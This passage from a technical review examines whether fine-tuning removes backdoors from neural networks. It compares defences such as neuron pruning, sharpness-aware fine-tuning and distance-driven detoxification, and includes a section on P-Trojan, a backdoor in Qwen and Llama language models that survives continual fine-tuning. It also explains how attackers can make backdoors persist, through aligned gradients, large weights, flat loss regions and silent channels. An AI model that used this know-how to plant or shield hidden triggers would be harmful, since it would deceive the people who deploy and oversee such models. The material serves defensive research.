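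The first term is the formula from the start of this section. The second bounds the error from treating the loss as linear, where κ is an upper bound on how sharply the backdoor loss curves. If the inner product is positive and the learning rate is small enough, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the step cannot raise the backdoor loss.

The proof that the two gradients do not oppose each other uses the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents images. Let *m* be the distance between the average embedding of clean target-class images and the average for other images. Let ε be the greatest distance allowed between the average triggered image and the average target-class image. In the simplest case, the inner product cannot be negative if

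$$m > \varepsilon$$

In this argument, clean training pulls along the vector **u**, which runs from the other images to the target class. The backdoor pulls along **u** + **d**, where **d** is the gap from the target class to the triggered images. If **u** has length *m* and **d** has length at most ε, the inner product of the two pulls is *m*² + ⟨**u**, **d**⟩, which is at least *m*(*m* − ε). So if the model represents triggered images almost exactly like real target images, training it to recognise the real ones also supports the backdoor.

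This may also explain why Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning fails when triggered images are mixed in with clean images of the target class, a result that seemed to contradict the erasure view. Under the condition above, mixing makes the clean gradient favour the backdoor. The proof does not apply directly to their models, which were ordinary classifiers, but the same reasoning does.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

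- The model stays in a region of weights where triggered images match their false captions closely and the curvature of the backdoor loss is limited.
- Each clean step is small enough to remain in that region.
- Changes to the weights can move the embeddings in every direction, and no direction is vastly easier than another. If some are easier, *m* must exceed ε by a larger factor.

The proof also covers only one step at a time, so these conditions must hold at every step of fine-tuning. It limits the average backdoor loss, which can fall even while the trigger stops working on a few images.

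The clean and backdoor gradients were weakly aligned. Their cosine averaged 0.035, an angle of about 88 degrees, and was positive in 75% of batches. After further training on clean data, the cosine averaged 0.045 and was positive in 92% of batches. For BadCLIP, an earlier backdoor from the same line of research, it averaged −0.001.

Because these cosines are small, the guarantee covers only very small learning rates. In the *BadCLIP++* model, the sharpest curvature of the backdoor loss was about 160,000. If the two gradients had the same length, the guarantee would rule out harm to the backdoor only for learning rates below 2 × 0.035 / 160,000, or about 0.0000004. That is far below the usual rates for fine-tuning BERT. A real update will rarely follow the most sharply curved direction, so larger steps may also leave the backdoor unharmed, but the proof does not establish that.

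The results of ordinary fine-tuning suggest that a backdoor can survive even if its gradient isn't strongly aligned with the clean one. The backdoor in *BadCLIP++* still worked 99.99% of the time. BadCLIP's gradient was almost exactly perpendicular to the clean one, yet its success rate fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%. The success rate of a plain patch trigger fell from 97.0% to 64.5%, but the researchers did not report the cosine between its gradient and the clean one, so it is unclear whether clean training opposed that backdoor or only disturbed it more.

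### Gradient alignment in language models

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* applies the principle of aligned gradients to language models. Its backdoor, P-Trojan, uses a trigger for which learning the hidden answer and learning the clean task require similar changes to the model, so each step of fine-tuning on clean data should reinforce the backdoor.

The researchers planted backdoors in a sentiment task and fine-tuned the models in two rounds. The first used clean sentiment data. The second used mathematics and programming, with some clean sentiment examples mixed in. They compared P-Trojan with a trigger of rare words, a trigger optimised only to produce the hidden answer, and a backdoor made by editing weights. The table gives the attack success rate at the start, after the first round and after the second:

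| Backdoor | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100%, 70%, 10% | 46%, 0%, 0% | 87%, 4%, 2% |
| Optimised, not aligned | 100%, 91%, 15% | 100%, 4%, 17% | 100%, 77%, 29% |
| Edited weights | 69%, 48%, 51% | 53%, 54%, 52% | 49%, 53%, 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100%, 100%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

P-Trojan kept at least 99% of its initial success in every model. The losses of earlier methods varied much more than the 50% to 70% range given in the paper's introduction. Rare-word triggers lost between 90% and 100% of their success over the two rounds, while edited weights lost almost nothing in two of the three models.

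The most useful comparison is the optimised trigger without alignment, which began at 100% in every model, as P-Trojan did, but ended between 15% and 29%. Optimising a trigger is therefore not enough to make it last, which supports the claim that alignment made the difference. The edited backdoors show that a backdoor can also persist without alignment, though they worked only about half the time.

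The cosines, 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the rare-word trigger, are harder to interpret. If they had been measured on the we  ights, even a cosine of 0.20 should have meant that the backdoor grew stronger at first, yet the rare-word trigger fell from 100% to 70% in the first round. But comparing gradients across all the weights was impractical, so the researchers used gradients on the model's internal representations of the text just before its output. Two gradients can point in similar directions there and still produce conflicting changes to earlier weights. The backdoor with the higher cosine survived longer in this comparison, but a cosine above zero doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning strengthens a backdoor, nor one below zero that it weakens it.

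Alignment protects a backdoor only while the gradient comes from the clean task. This fits the earlier result that the backdoor and sentiment accuracy both declined when the second round contained no clean sentiment examples. Training on unrelated data may therefore weaken an aligned backdoor more than training on the task it is hidden in, but it may also reduce accuracy on that task, which the defender wants to keep.

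The order of training made little difference to the result. P-Trojan still worked 98% of the time when mathematics and programming came before the clean sentiment data. It also still worked 100% of the time when the researchers hid it in a mathematics task instead.

### Backdoors along directions the classifier already uses

Eggen and colleagues did not optimise for gradient alignment, but their backdoors may benefit from it. These backdoors amplify a direction that already separates the class supplying the triggered images from the attacker's target class.

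The final-layer formula suggests how clean training can strengthen the trigger's push. Relative to the midpoint between the classes, target images lie in the trigger's direction and source images lie in the opposite direction. According to the four cases above, both strengthen the push. Clean training needs this direction to tell the classes apart, and the trigger uses the same direction. Only images on the wrong side of the midpoint weaken the push.

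This could explain why these backdoors survived five epochs of plain fine-tuning, the same number the researchers had used to adapt the original models to each dataset. But the researchers did not isolate the cause, because they neither compared the gradients nor amplified an equally strong direction that the classifier did not need.

The clean gradient should oppose the backdoor once the amplification starts to cause mistakes. For one pair of blood-cell types, Eggen and colleagues varied the strength of the amplification before any fine-tuning:

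| Strength | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.05 | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 92.3% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 80.7% |

At a strength of 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the backdoor did not measurably reduce this model's accuracy, so clean data provided little gradient to undo it. At 1.0, the model misclassified about a fifth of clean images, and correcting those errors should reduce some of the amplification. The backdoor that is strongest before fine-tuning might therefore not be the most durable. Repeating the fine-tuning test at each strength would show whether this is true.

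Some of the apparent persistence also arises because the trigger can fool a model that has no backdoor. On this pair of blood cells, the trigger changed the clean model's answer 19% of the time and the backdoored model's 96% of the time, so fine-tuning had a lot to remove. For a vision transformer and a trigger that made it classify cars as trucks, the figures were 91% and 95%, so even perfect removal of the backdoor would have left the attack working about nine times out of ten.

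### How Adam changes the effect of a small gradient

All the formulas so far assume plain gradient descent, in which a weight's step is proportional to its gradient. Many people instead train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. In simplified form, its update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here *m* is a running average of the weight's gradient and *v* is a running average of the squared gradient. The small constant ε, often 0.00000001, prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady, *m* and the square root of *v* have the same size, so they cancel and the weight moves by about the learning rate. The table compares one step of each method:

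| Steady gradient | Plain descent at rate 0.01 | Adam at rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000099 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.000005 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a gradient of 0.000001, Adam moves the weight about a thousand times as far as plain gradient descent, even though its learning rate is a thousand times lower. The difference between a tiny gradient and none therefore matters much more under Adam. A channel that receives a tiny gradient may barely move under plain descent but still move at nearly full speed under Adam. Without weight decay, a channel whose gradient is exactly zero doesn't move under either.

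Adam also amplifies gradients that rarely reach the channel. Suppose the channel activates in one batch out of 100, always with the same gradient. Under plain gradient descent, the weight moves at a hundredth of the speed it would if every batch activated the channel. Adam divides the average gradient, *m*, by the square root of the average squared gradient. Both averages fall to a hundredth, but the square root falls only to a tenth, so the weight moves at about a tenth of full speed. If the gradient keeps changing sign, however, *m* stays near zero and the weight barely moves.

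Adam's rescaling can reverse the effect on a backdoor. For example, a model with two weights might have a clean gradient of (1, −0.001) and a backdoor gradient of (0.1, 1). Their inner product is 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099, which is positive, so a step of plain descent strengthens the backdoor slightly. If the gradients are steady, Adam moves both weights by equal amounts, as though the clean gradient were (1, −1). The inner product is then 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the step weakens the backdoor.

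The cosine between raw gradients therefore doesn't reliably predict what Adam will do. Avoiding the weights with the largest gradients is also unreliable, because Adam may move the other weights almost as far. Choudhary and colleagues obtained their nine results using gradient descent with momentum, and the same backdoors could fade in a different order under Adam.

Under Adam, large weights protect a backdoor more than small gradients do. Each step is limited to roughly the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.00001 a steady gradient needs about 2,000 steps to bring a weight of 0.02 to zero and 400,000 steps for a weight of 4. A short fine-tuning run could therefore erase a channel made of many small weights but barely affect one made of a few large ones. This supports the view that strong trigger signals resist fine-tuning, but only when their strength comes from large weights.

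Weight decay can shrink a weight even when its gradient from the clean data is exactly zero. Some versions of Adam add the decay to the gradient before rescaling it, so the decay alone gives such a weight a small, steady gradient, which Adam enlarges to a full step. In the one-neuron example, with weights of 4 and 5 and a learning rate of 0.00001, the push would fall from 20 to 8 in about 163,000 steps. AdamW, a common variant, applies the decay separately without rescaling it. With the same settings and a decay constant of 0.0005, the same fall would take about 92 million steps.

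## Whether defenders can create the missing gradient

In clean fine-tuning, the gradient on a channel's output weight is the error on the target class times the channel's activation. A channel that is silent on clean data has no activation, so it receives no gradient. If the model already classifies its clean data almost perfectly, there is almost no error, so even an active channel receives very little gradient.

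A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still disturb the model's weights, which may activate the channel on clean images or cause errors that training then corrects. The defender can also reset some weights or push them away from their starting values. Since 2021, researchers have built defences on each of these ideas, and most work with 5% of the training data or less.

### Noise that activates the channel

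In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) searched for the small weight changes that most increase the loss on clean images. They multiplied a neuron's incoming weights by 1 + *p* and its bias by 1 + *q*, choosing *p* and *q* between −0.4 and 0.4.

In the road-sign classifier, the sticker neuron multiplies the yellow neuron's activation by a weight of 2 and adds a bias of −1. On a clean warning sign the yellow neuron's activation is 0.4, so the sum is −0.2 and the sticker neuron is off. If a defender raises the weight by 40% and shrinks the bias by 40%, the sum becomes 2.8 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.52. This turns the neuron on, and it pushes the clean image towards "speed limit", which creates an error that training can correct.

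Noise of this kind cannot activate every neuron. If a clean image gives a neuron no input, its sum equals its bias, and a bias of −1 stays negative when multiplied by anything between 0.6 and 1.4. The gradient used to search for harmful noise is also zero while the neuron is off, so the search depends on a random start that already switches the neuron on. For the sticker neuron on a warning sign, about a quarter of random starts would do so.

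The noise activated the backdoors that Wu and Wang tested. Under the same limit on the noise, two backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers made more errors than a clean one. In most of those errors, the predicted class was the attacker's target, although none of the images contained a trigger.

Their defence, adversarial neuron pruning, uses this sensitivity to decide which neurons to delete. Each neuron gets a mask *m* between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and the defender solves

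$$\min_{\mathbf{m}} \Big[\alpha\, L(\mathbf{m}\mathbf{w},\, \mathbf{b}) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\mathbf{p},\,\mathbf{q}} L\big((\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{p})\mathbf{w},\, (1+\mathbf{q})\mathbf{b}\big)\Big]$$

The first term keeps the masked model accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst noise. With α at 0.2, the second term has four times the weight of the first. In each of 2,000 rounds, the defender draws random noise, takes one step to make it more harmful, and then adjusts the masks to lower the loss. After the last round, the defender deletes every neuron whose mask has fallen below 0.2. There is only one mask per neuron, and an 18-layer network has 4,810 neurons compared with 11 million weights, so 500 clean images were enough to learn the masks.

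These are the averages for six CIFAR-10 backdoors, with 500 clean images for each method:

| Method | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 12.4% | 3.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 points |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Plain fine-tuning at the higher learning rate removed nearly as much, so ordinary clean training was effective against these backdoors, but adding noise preserved more of the model's accuracy. When Wu and Wang optimised the masks without noise, the attack success rate stayed high throughout and no mask came close to zero.

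More noise can weaken the defense. Against a blended trigger, a 10-step search with the limit at 40% left an attack success rate of 31%, while the one-step search left 0.5%. Wu and Wang explain that a strong search makes too many neurons look suspicious.

### Training on the noisy model

*BAN* uses the same kind of noise to retrain the weights instead of deleting neurons. Its loss is

$$L(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{b}) + \lambda\, L\big((1+\mathbf{p})\mathbf{w},\, (1+\mathbf{q})\mathbf{b}\big)$$

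with λ at 0.5. The first term is the ordinary clean loss. The second asks the noisy model to give the correct answers too. In the example above, suppose that the noisy model gives the warning sign a 5% chance of being a speed limit. The gradient on the sticker neuron's weight in the second term is then 0.05 × 2 × 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.056, where plain fine-tuning supplies 0.

The defender runs this for 25 epochs on 5% of the training data, with a learning rate of 0.005. The comparison run used identical settings without the noise term, so any difference between the two comes from the noise. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rates were:

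| Trigger | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.4% | 87.8% | 2.0% |
| Blended image | 100% | 99.99% | 4.1% |
| Warped image | 99.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Different for each image | 97.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Reduced colour depth | 99.9% | 4.5% | 2.6% |

Average clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.4%, a drop about one point larger than with plain fine-tuning. The first two rows are the best evidence in this literature that a defender can create gradient that clean data does not supply. In the other three rows, little of the backdoor was left for the noise to remove.

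The same experiments count against the strong-signal view. *BAN* separates the features that support correct answers from the rest and measures the final layer's loss when it uses only the rest. This loss is higher when the backdoor's features are more prominent. It was 0.26 for the patch and 0.20 for the blended image, but between 2.2 and 2.8 for the other three triggers. Plain fine-tuning removed those three backdoors but not the other two. The five triggers differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

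Some of the patch trigger's resistance came from the gentle fine-tuning settings. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports that plain fine-tuning reduced a patch trigger's success rate to 1.7% with a learning rate of 0.01 for 100 epochs, and with 10% of the training data poisoned instead of 5%. The blended trigger still succeeded 82% of the time, so longer training did not help equally with both.

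Noise was also less effective in a different architecture. In a Swin transformer, the blended trigger still worked 26% of the time after *BAN*'s fine-tuning, and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 79.2%. Plain fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by nearly as much, and the trigger still worked 100% of the time.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu, Wei and colleagues argue that plain fine-tuning fails because a backdoored model already fits the clean data well, so its errors are small and the gradients are tiny everywhere. In the last convolutional layer of their classifiers, the gradients on backdoor neurons were no larger than those on other neurons, and fine-tuning barely changed the size of any neuron's weights.

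Their remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}} \max_{\mathbf{e}} L(\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{e})$$

Each step has two parts. The first moves the weights temporarily in the direction that raises the clean loss, by

$$e_i = \rho\,\frac{w_i^2\, g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j (w_j g_j)^2}}$$

where *g* is the clean gradient and ρ sets the size of the disturbance. The second computes the gradient at this worse point and applies it to the original weights.

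This formula squares the weight, so large weights move most. If weights of 4 and 0.4 have the same gradient, the first moves 100 times as far. Zhu, Wei and colleagues chose this scaling because neurons whose activations change most when the trigger appears also tend to have larger weights. They found this correlation in all ten backdoors they plotted. After sharpness-aware fine-tuning, the weights of those neurons had shrunk most.

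Large weights protect a backdoor against disturbances of a fixed size, but here larger weights receive a larger disturbance. The backdoor neurons are not extreme outliers, though, since most neurons' weight norms in the plots lie between about 0.2 and 0.4. The correlation between backdoors and large weights also comes from learned backdoors, and an attacker who edits weights by hand can keep them within the normal range, as Hong and colleagues did.

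Sharpness-aware fine-tuning doesn't disturb a weight whose gradient is zero, because *g* multiplies the whole formula. If the channel shares earlier neurons with ordinary recognition, disturbing those neurons might still switch it on. In the road-sign classifier, this would require the yellow neuron's activation on a warning sign to rise from 0.4 to just above 0.5. But an isolated channel, like the one Cao and colleagues built, takes no input from the rest of the network, so it would stay inactive at the disturbed point and its gradient there would also be zero. Their argument against plain fine-tuning therefore applies equally to sharpness-aware fine-tuning.

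The method worked well on learned backdoors. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, it reduced the average attack success rate of ten backdoors from 95.7% to 2.5%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it only to 38.8%. Clean accuracy rose slightly. With only 500 images, the blended trigger's success rate fell to 3.0%, compared with 88.0% after plain fine-tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, however, average clean accuracy dropped from 56.4% to 52.2%.

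### Resetting weights before fine-tuning

The two-stage defence in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* creates large errors on purpose. It first trains a copy of the model to get clean images wrong, until accuracy on CIFAR-10 is down to about 10%. It then adds up how far each neuron's weights moved:

$$\text{change}_k = \sum_i \big|w_{ki}^{\text{after}} - w_{ki}^{\text{before}}\big|$$

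The defender then returns to the original model, selects the 15% of neurons that changed most, and zeroes the 70% of their weights that changed most. In the second stage, the defender fine-tunes the model on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

Training a model to fail on clean images reveals backdoor neurons because they provide an easy way to fail. The neurons that changed most during this training tended to be the same ones that changed most when the model unlearned the attacker's answer on triggered images. As errors on clean images increased, the activations on triggered images rose, while those on clean images hardly changed.

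They also measured the gradients directly over one epoch of this training. Neurons in the last convolutional layer had larger average gradients in four backdoored models than in a clean one. Clean images can therefore produce gradients in these backdoor neurons when the error is large. This suggests that the neurons are not completely silent on clean images, and that the gradient was missing in plain fine-tuning because the error was too small. A completely silent neuron's weights would not change during the first stage unless changes to earlier layers activated it, so the defence would be unlikely to select it.

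The second stage adds a penalty on the size of the gradient, because the researchers found that plain fine-tuning partly restores the backdoor. This table gives attack success rates after the reset and after each kind of fine-tuning:

| Trigger | After reset | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Blended image | 0.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 0.0% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
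| Hidden pattern, different for each image | 0.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% |

Clean accuracy was 81% to 83% after the reset and about 91% after either kind of fine-tuning. The increases in attack success are small, and a rate of 1% or 2% may just be ordinary misclassification. But in the last row, attack success differs by six points between the two kinds of fine-tuning at similar accuracy, so plain fine-tuning probably rebuilt part of that backdoor. Clean data can do this if the remaining weights still favour the old solution.

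Penalising large gradients sounds like the opposite of sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which removes backdoors by creating them. In practice the two are close relatives. To avoid computing second derivatives, the two-stage defence replaces the gradient of its penalised loss with

$$0.3\,\nabla L(\mathbf{w}) + 0.7\,\nabla L\Big(\mathbf{w} + 0.05\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert}\Big)$$

The second part is the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Zhu, Wei and colleagues also use this gradient, but they perturb large weights more.

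### Pushing the weights away

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* starts from the observation that fine-tuning often stops where the clean loss and the backdoor loss are both low. Its researchers drew a straight line from the backdoored weights through the fine-tuned ones and kept going:

$$\mathbf{w}_t = \mathbf{w}_{\text{start}} + t\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{start}})$$

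Between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, the backdoor loss stayed almost flat for all of the four backdoors except the patch trigger. Beyond *t* = 1 it rose sharply, and the attack success rate fell with little harm to clean accuracy. Clean fine-tuning had therefore moved the weights in a direction that weakens these backdoors, but not far enough. This fits leakage better than silence, because a silent channel's own weights would not have moved at any value of *t*.

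To explain the curve, the researchers assume that the original training had minimised the backdoor loss. Its slope at the starting point is then zero, and the first change comes from its curvature:

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}} \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,\mathbf{d}^{\mathsf T} H\, \mathbf{d}$$

Here **d** is the full change made by fine-tuning, and *H* describes how the backdoor loss curves. Doubling **d** quadruples the increase in backdoor loss. They present this as a local approximation, and it cannot predict how far fine-tuning must move a particular model to remove its backdoor.

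The defence makes distance the goal. It minimises

$$-\lVert \mathbf{w}_s - \mathbf{w}_{s,\text{start}} \rVert + \lambda \max\big(0,\; L_{\text{clean}} - 0.1\big)$$

where **w**ₛ contains only the weights of the linear layers. As long as the clean loss is below 0.1, nothing in this formula holds the weights back. Above 0.1, the penalty pulls the model towards correct answers again. After each step the method rescales the selected weights to limit their overall size, because simply enlarging them all would add distance without changing the predictions.

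The distance term alone does not solve the silent-channel problem, because it pushes each weight in proportion to how far that weight has already moved, so a weight that has not moved gets no push. The rescaling does reach silent weights in the selected layers, and the distance term then magnifies any small shift this causes. The tests used learned backdoors, so it is unknown whether this would weaken or strengthen a deliberately silent channel.

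With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the method reduced the average attack success rate across seven backdoors to about 0.5% and raised clean accuracy from 91.0% to 91.9%. It also worked on three backdoors when the clean data consisted of 2,500 computer-generated images, reducing each attack's success rate to 1.2% or less.

An attacker who expects fine-tuning can train the backdoor into a wide, flat region of low loss. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning depends on finding a nearby point with a high loss, and in a flat region there may be none within reach. The researchers built such backdoors at three levels of flatness. At the highest level the attack success rates after each defence were:

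| Defence | Patch trigger | Blended trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.2% | 82.2% |
| Super-fine-tuning | 73.2% | 95.2% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 54.8% | 91.9% |
| Distance-Driven Detoxification | 1.2% | 2.7% |

This is a demanding test, but the attack targets defences that stay close to the starting weights. An attacker who knew about this defence might instead try to make the backdoor depend on something the linear layers need for clean accuracy, as Eggen and colleagues' designs do.

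Choosing λ is difficult in practice because a defender can see only the accuracy, not how often the trigger works. At the default of 10, average accuracy over three backdoored models was 92.1% and the blended trigger worked 0.2% of the time. At 40, accuracy was 92.5% and the blended trigger worked 23.4% of the time. A defender tuning for accuracy would therefore choose 40 over 10, even though it is the worse setting.

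### Reconstructing what the trigger does

The methods described so far disturb the weights, which may or may not affect the channel. Before changing the weights, Iwahana and colleagues estimate how the trigger changes the features that enter the final layer. A defender can use that estimate to imitate triggered images without having any.

They reason that a trigger is designed to change the image very little, so its effect on the features should be small as well, yet large enough to produce the target answer. For each class *k* they therefore compute the smallest shift **s** that, added to the features of any clean image in the dataset, makes *k* win:

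$$\min_{\mathbf{s}}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_j,\; \mathbf{x}_i + \mathbf{s} \rangle \geq 0$$

The condition must hold for every image *i* and every other class *j*. The problem is convex, so standard software reliably finds the best solution.

The attacker's target class should stand out because the backdoor has made it unusually easy to reach. In a CIFAR-10 model with a patch trigger, the shift for the target class was 2.35 standard deviations shorter than the average over all classes. The next shortest shift was 0.44 standard deviations below the average. In a clean model, the shortest was 1.48 below, which does not pass the threshold of 2. On three datasets with six backdoors each, the method identified the target class every time.

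The last step is to fine-tune on a loss with two terms, one for the clean features and one for the same features with the target's shift added. Both terms use the image's true class as the label.

In the sticker example, this creates a gradient even though clean images never activate the neuron. On a clean stop sign, the neuron's activation is 0, so its output weight of 2 gets no gradient. The logits are 4 for "stop", 1 for "warning" and 0 for "speed limit". If the shift adds 2 to the neuron's activation, the "speed limit" logit rises to 4 and ties with "stop". The model then gives "speed limit" a probability of 49%, so the gradient on the output weight is 0.49 × 2 = 0.98.

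In a real network, the smallest shift spreads over many features and is largest in those with the largest final-layer weights. A backdoor that relies on a large activation and a small output weight would therefore be harder to recover. The trigger may also shift the features further than this minimum, so a model that resists the estimated shift might not resist the real one. Requiring the estimated shift to work for every clean image partly offsets this, because the shift must then be large enough for the most resistant image.

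Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 epochs on 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The defense was least effective against the patch trigger, which still had a 10.9% success rate.

### Comparisons on the same backdoored models

Success rates from different papers are not directly comparable, because the models, the poisoned share and the learning rates all differ. But the two-stage defence and Distance-Driven Detoxification started from models with identical accuracy and attack success rates on seven backdoors. Their results can go side by side, together with the older methods from the same tests:

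| Trigger | Plain fine-tuning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Sharpness-aware | Two-stage | Distance-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.5% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Blended image | 96.1% | 84.9% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Warped image | 17.1% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 78.4% | 40.0% | 6.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Different for each image | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
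| Striped pattern | 2.4% | 36.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Hidden pattern, different for each image | 74.8% | 60.2% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| **Average** | 38.9% | 32.8% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| **Clean accuracy** | 92.1% | 90.7% | 92.5% | 91.7% | 91.9% |

Plain fine-tuning was enough for three of the seven triggers, so the methods are best compared on the four where it failed. On those four, the last three methods removed most of the remaining backdoor effect with almost no loss of accuracy. The differences between these three methods are small except on the blended and low-frequency triggers, and each figure comes from a single backdoored model.

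Adversarial neuron pruning did far worse here than in Wu and Wang's own tests, where it cut a blended trigger's success rate to 0.5%. Zhu, Wei and colleagues also saw it fail on a blended trigger, and they suspect that the right pruning threshold varies between backdoors. A defender without the trigger has no way to find the right threshold.

Iwahana and colleagues tested several of these methods on new models, and the ranking changed:

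| Method | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Road signs, attack success | Road signs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.7% | 93.7% | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 49.3% | 89.9% | 59.4% | 84.2% |
| Two-stage | 47.4% | 79.8% | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 2.0% | 92.9% | 34.1% | 94.6% |
| Reconstructed shift | 2.4% | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% |
| SAU | 1.1% | 90.0% | 0.1% | 92.9% |

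The two-stage defence averaged an attack success rate of about 2% in its own paper. On one of the new CIFAR-10 models, it reduced accuracy to 29% and left the attack success rate at 91%, which suggests that its default settings did not suit that network. On the German road signs, a plain patch trigger still worked 100% of the time after pruning, the two-stage defence and sharpness-aware fine-tuning. The reconstructed shift reduced the trigger's success rate to 6.8%.

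SAU had the lowest attack success rates on both datasets. It searches for changes to clean images that mislead the model as a trigger would, then trains the model to resist them. Like the reconstructed shift, it imitates the trigger's effect, and these were the only two methods in the table that remained effective on road signs. SAU reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points. Iwahana and colleagues did not test Distance-Driven Detoxification, so their results don't show how it compares with the reconstructed shift. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* tested it and SAU on the same seven CIFAR-10 backdoors. SAU left an average attack success rate of 1.0% and clean accuracy of 89.9%, compared with 0.5% and 91.9% for Distance-Driven Detoxification.

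All of these tests used backdoors that a network had learned from triggered images. There is no evidence on whether the defences work against handcrafted channels that stay completely inactive on clean data, and the formulas give reason to doubt that neuron noise and sharpness-aware fine-tuning in particular would. A defence that imitates the trigger's effect could in principle activate such a channel if its search finds the right features.

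### Relearning the backdoor

The weights behind a backdoor may remain even when the attack success rate is low. One way to check is to retrain the purified model briefly on a few triggered images and see how quickly the backdoor returns. A clean model given the same retraining serves as the control.

The one-neuron example suggests why the two might differ. Suppose a backdoor needs a push of 8, and fine-tuning has left a trigger weight of 4 and an output weight of 1.9. The push is then 7.6, so the attack fails. If retraining includes a triggered image labeled with the attacker's answer, the error on that image might be −0.5, since the model is already close to giving that answer. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the output weight to 2.1 and the trigger weight to about 4.1, which increases the push to 8.6.

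In a clean model where both weights are 0.1, the push is 0.01. Even with an error of −1, each step raises both weights by only 10%, so the push takes about 36 steps to pass 8. The other model had the same attack success rate before retraining, but it had kept nearly all of the channel.

This fits earlier results from Sha and colleagues and from Zhu, Hu and colleagues, who found that purified models regained their backdoors much more readily than clean models learned them. Relearning matters in practice if the owner keeps training the model on data that an attacker can influence. If the owner never trains it again, what remains of the backdoor in the weights is harmless unless some other input can activate it.

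### Other triggers for the same backdoor

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues looked for such inputs. They first measured the average direction in which the original trigger shifts a model's features. They then searched, one image at a time, for small pixel changes that produce the attacker's answer and shift the features in the same direction.

The measured direction captures the backdoor. Abad and colleagues took 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and shifted their features along it by different amounts. The average probability of the target class was about 7% with no shift and about 90% at 60% of the shift that the trigger causes. A defence that shortened the trigger's shift by a third would therefore have left most of these images misclassified.

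After *BAN*'s fine-tuning, the original triggers succeeded on 8% to 21% of CIFAR-10 images, and the new ones on 74% to 87%. After a second defence, which trains the model to match a clean teacher model's internal attention patterns, the original triggers succeeded on 7% to 10% and the new ones on 63% to 85%. Abad and colleagues also gave the defender the original trigger and fine-tuned on triggered images with correct labels. This usually removed the response to that trigger, but many of the new triggers kept working.

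Retraining on the new triggers did not solve the problem either. On CIFAR-10, they still activated three of the four kinds of backdoor more than 95% of the time. Abad and colleagues conclude that defences should target the direction in feature space instead of particular input patterns.

Small, well-chosen pixel changes can also fool models that have no backdoor. Under the same limit of changing each pixel by up to 12.5% of its range, an ordinary search that ignored the backdoor's direction produced the target answer in 94% to 100% of cases on the backdoored CIFAR-10 models before any defence. A search therefore did not need to follow the backdoor's direction to succeed, and some of the 74% to 87% may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

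Abad and colleagues applied the original triggers to clean models, where they worked no more often than chance. But their main results do not include running the same search for new triggers on clean models. The results therefore show that purified models remain easy to fool, but not how much of that weakness comes from the backdoor.

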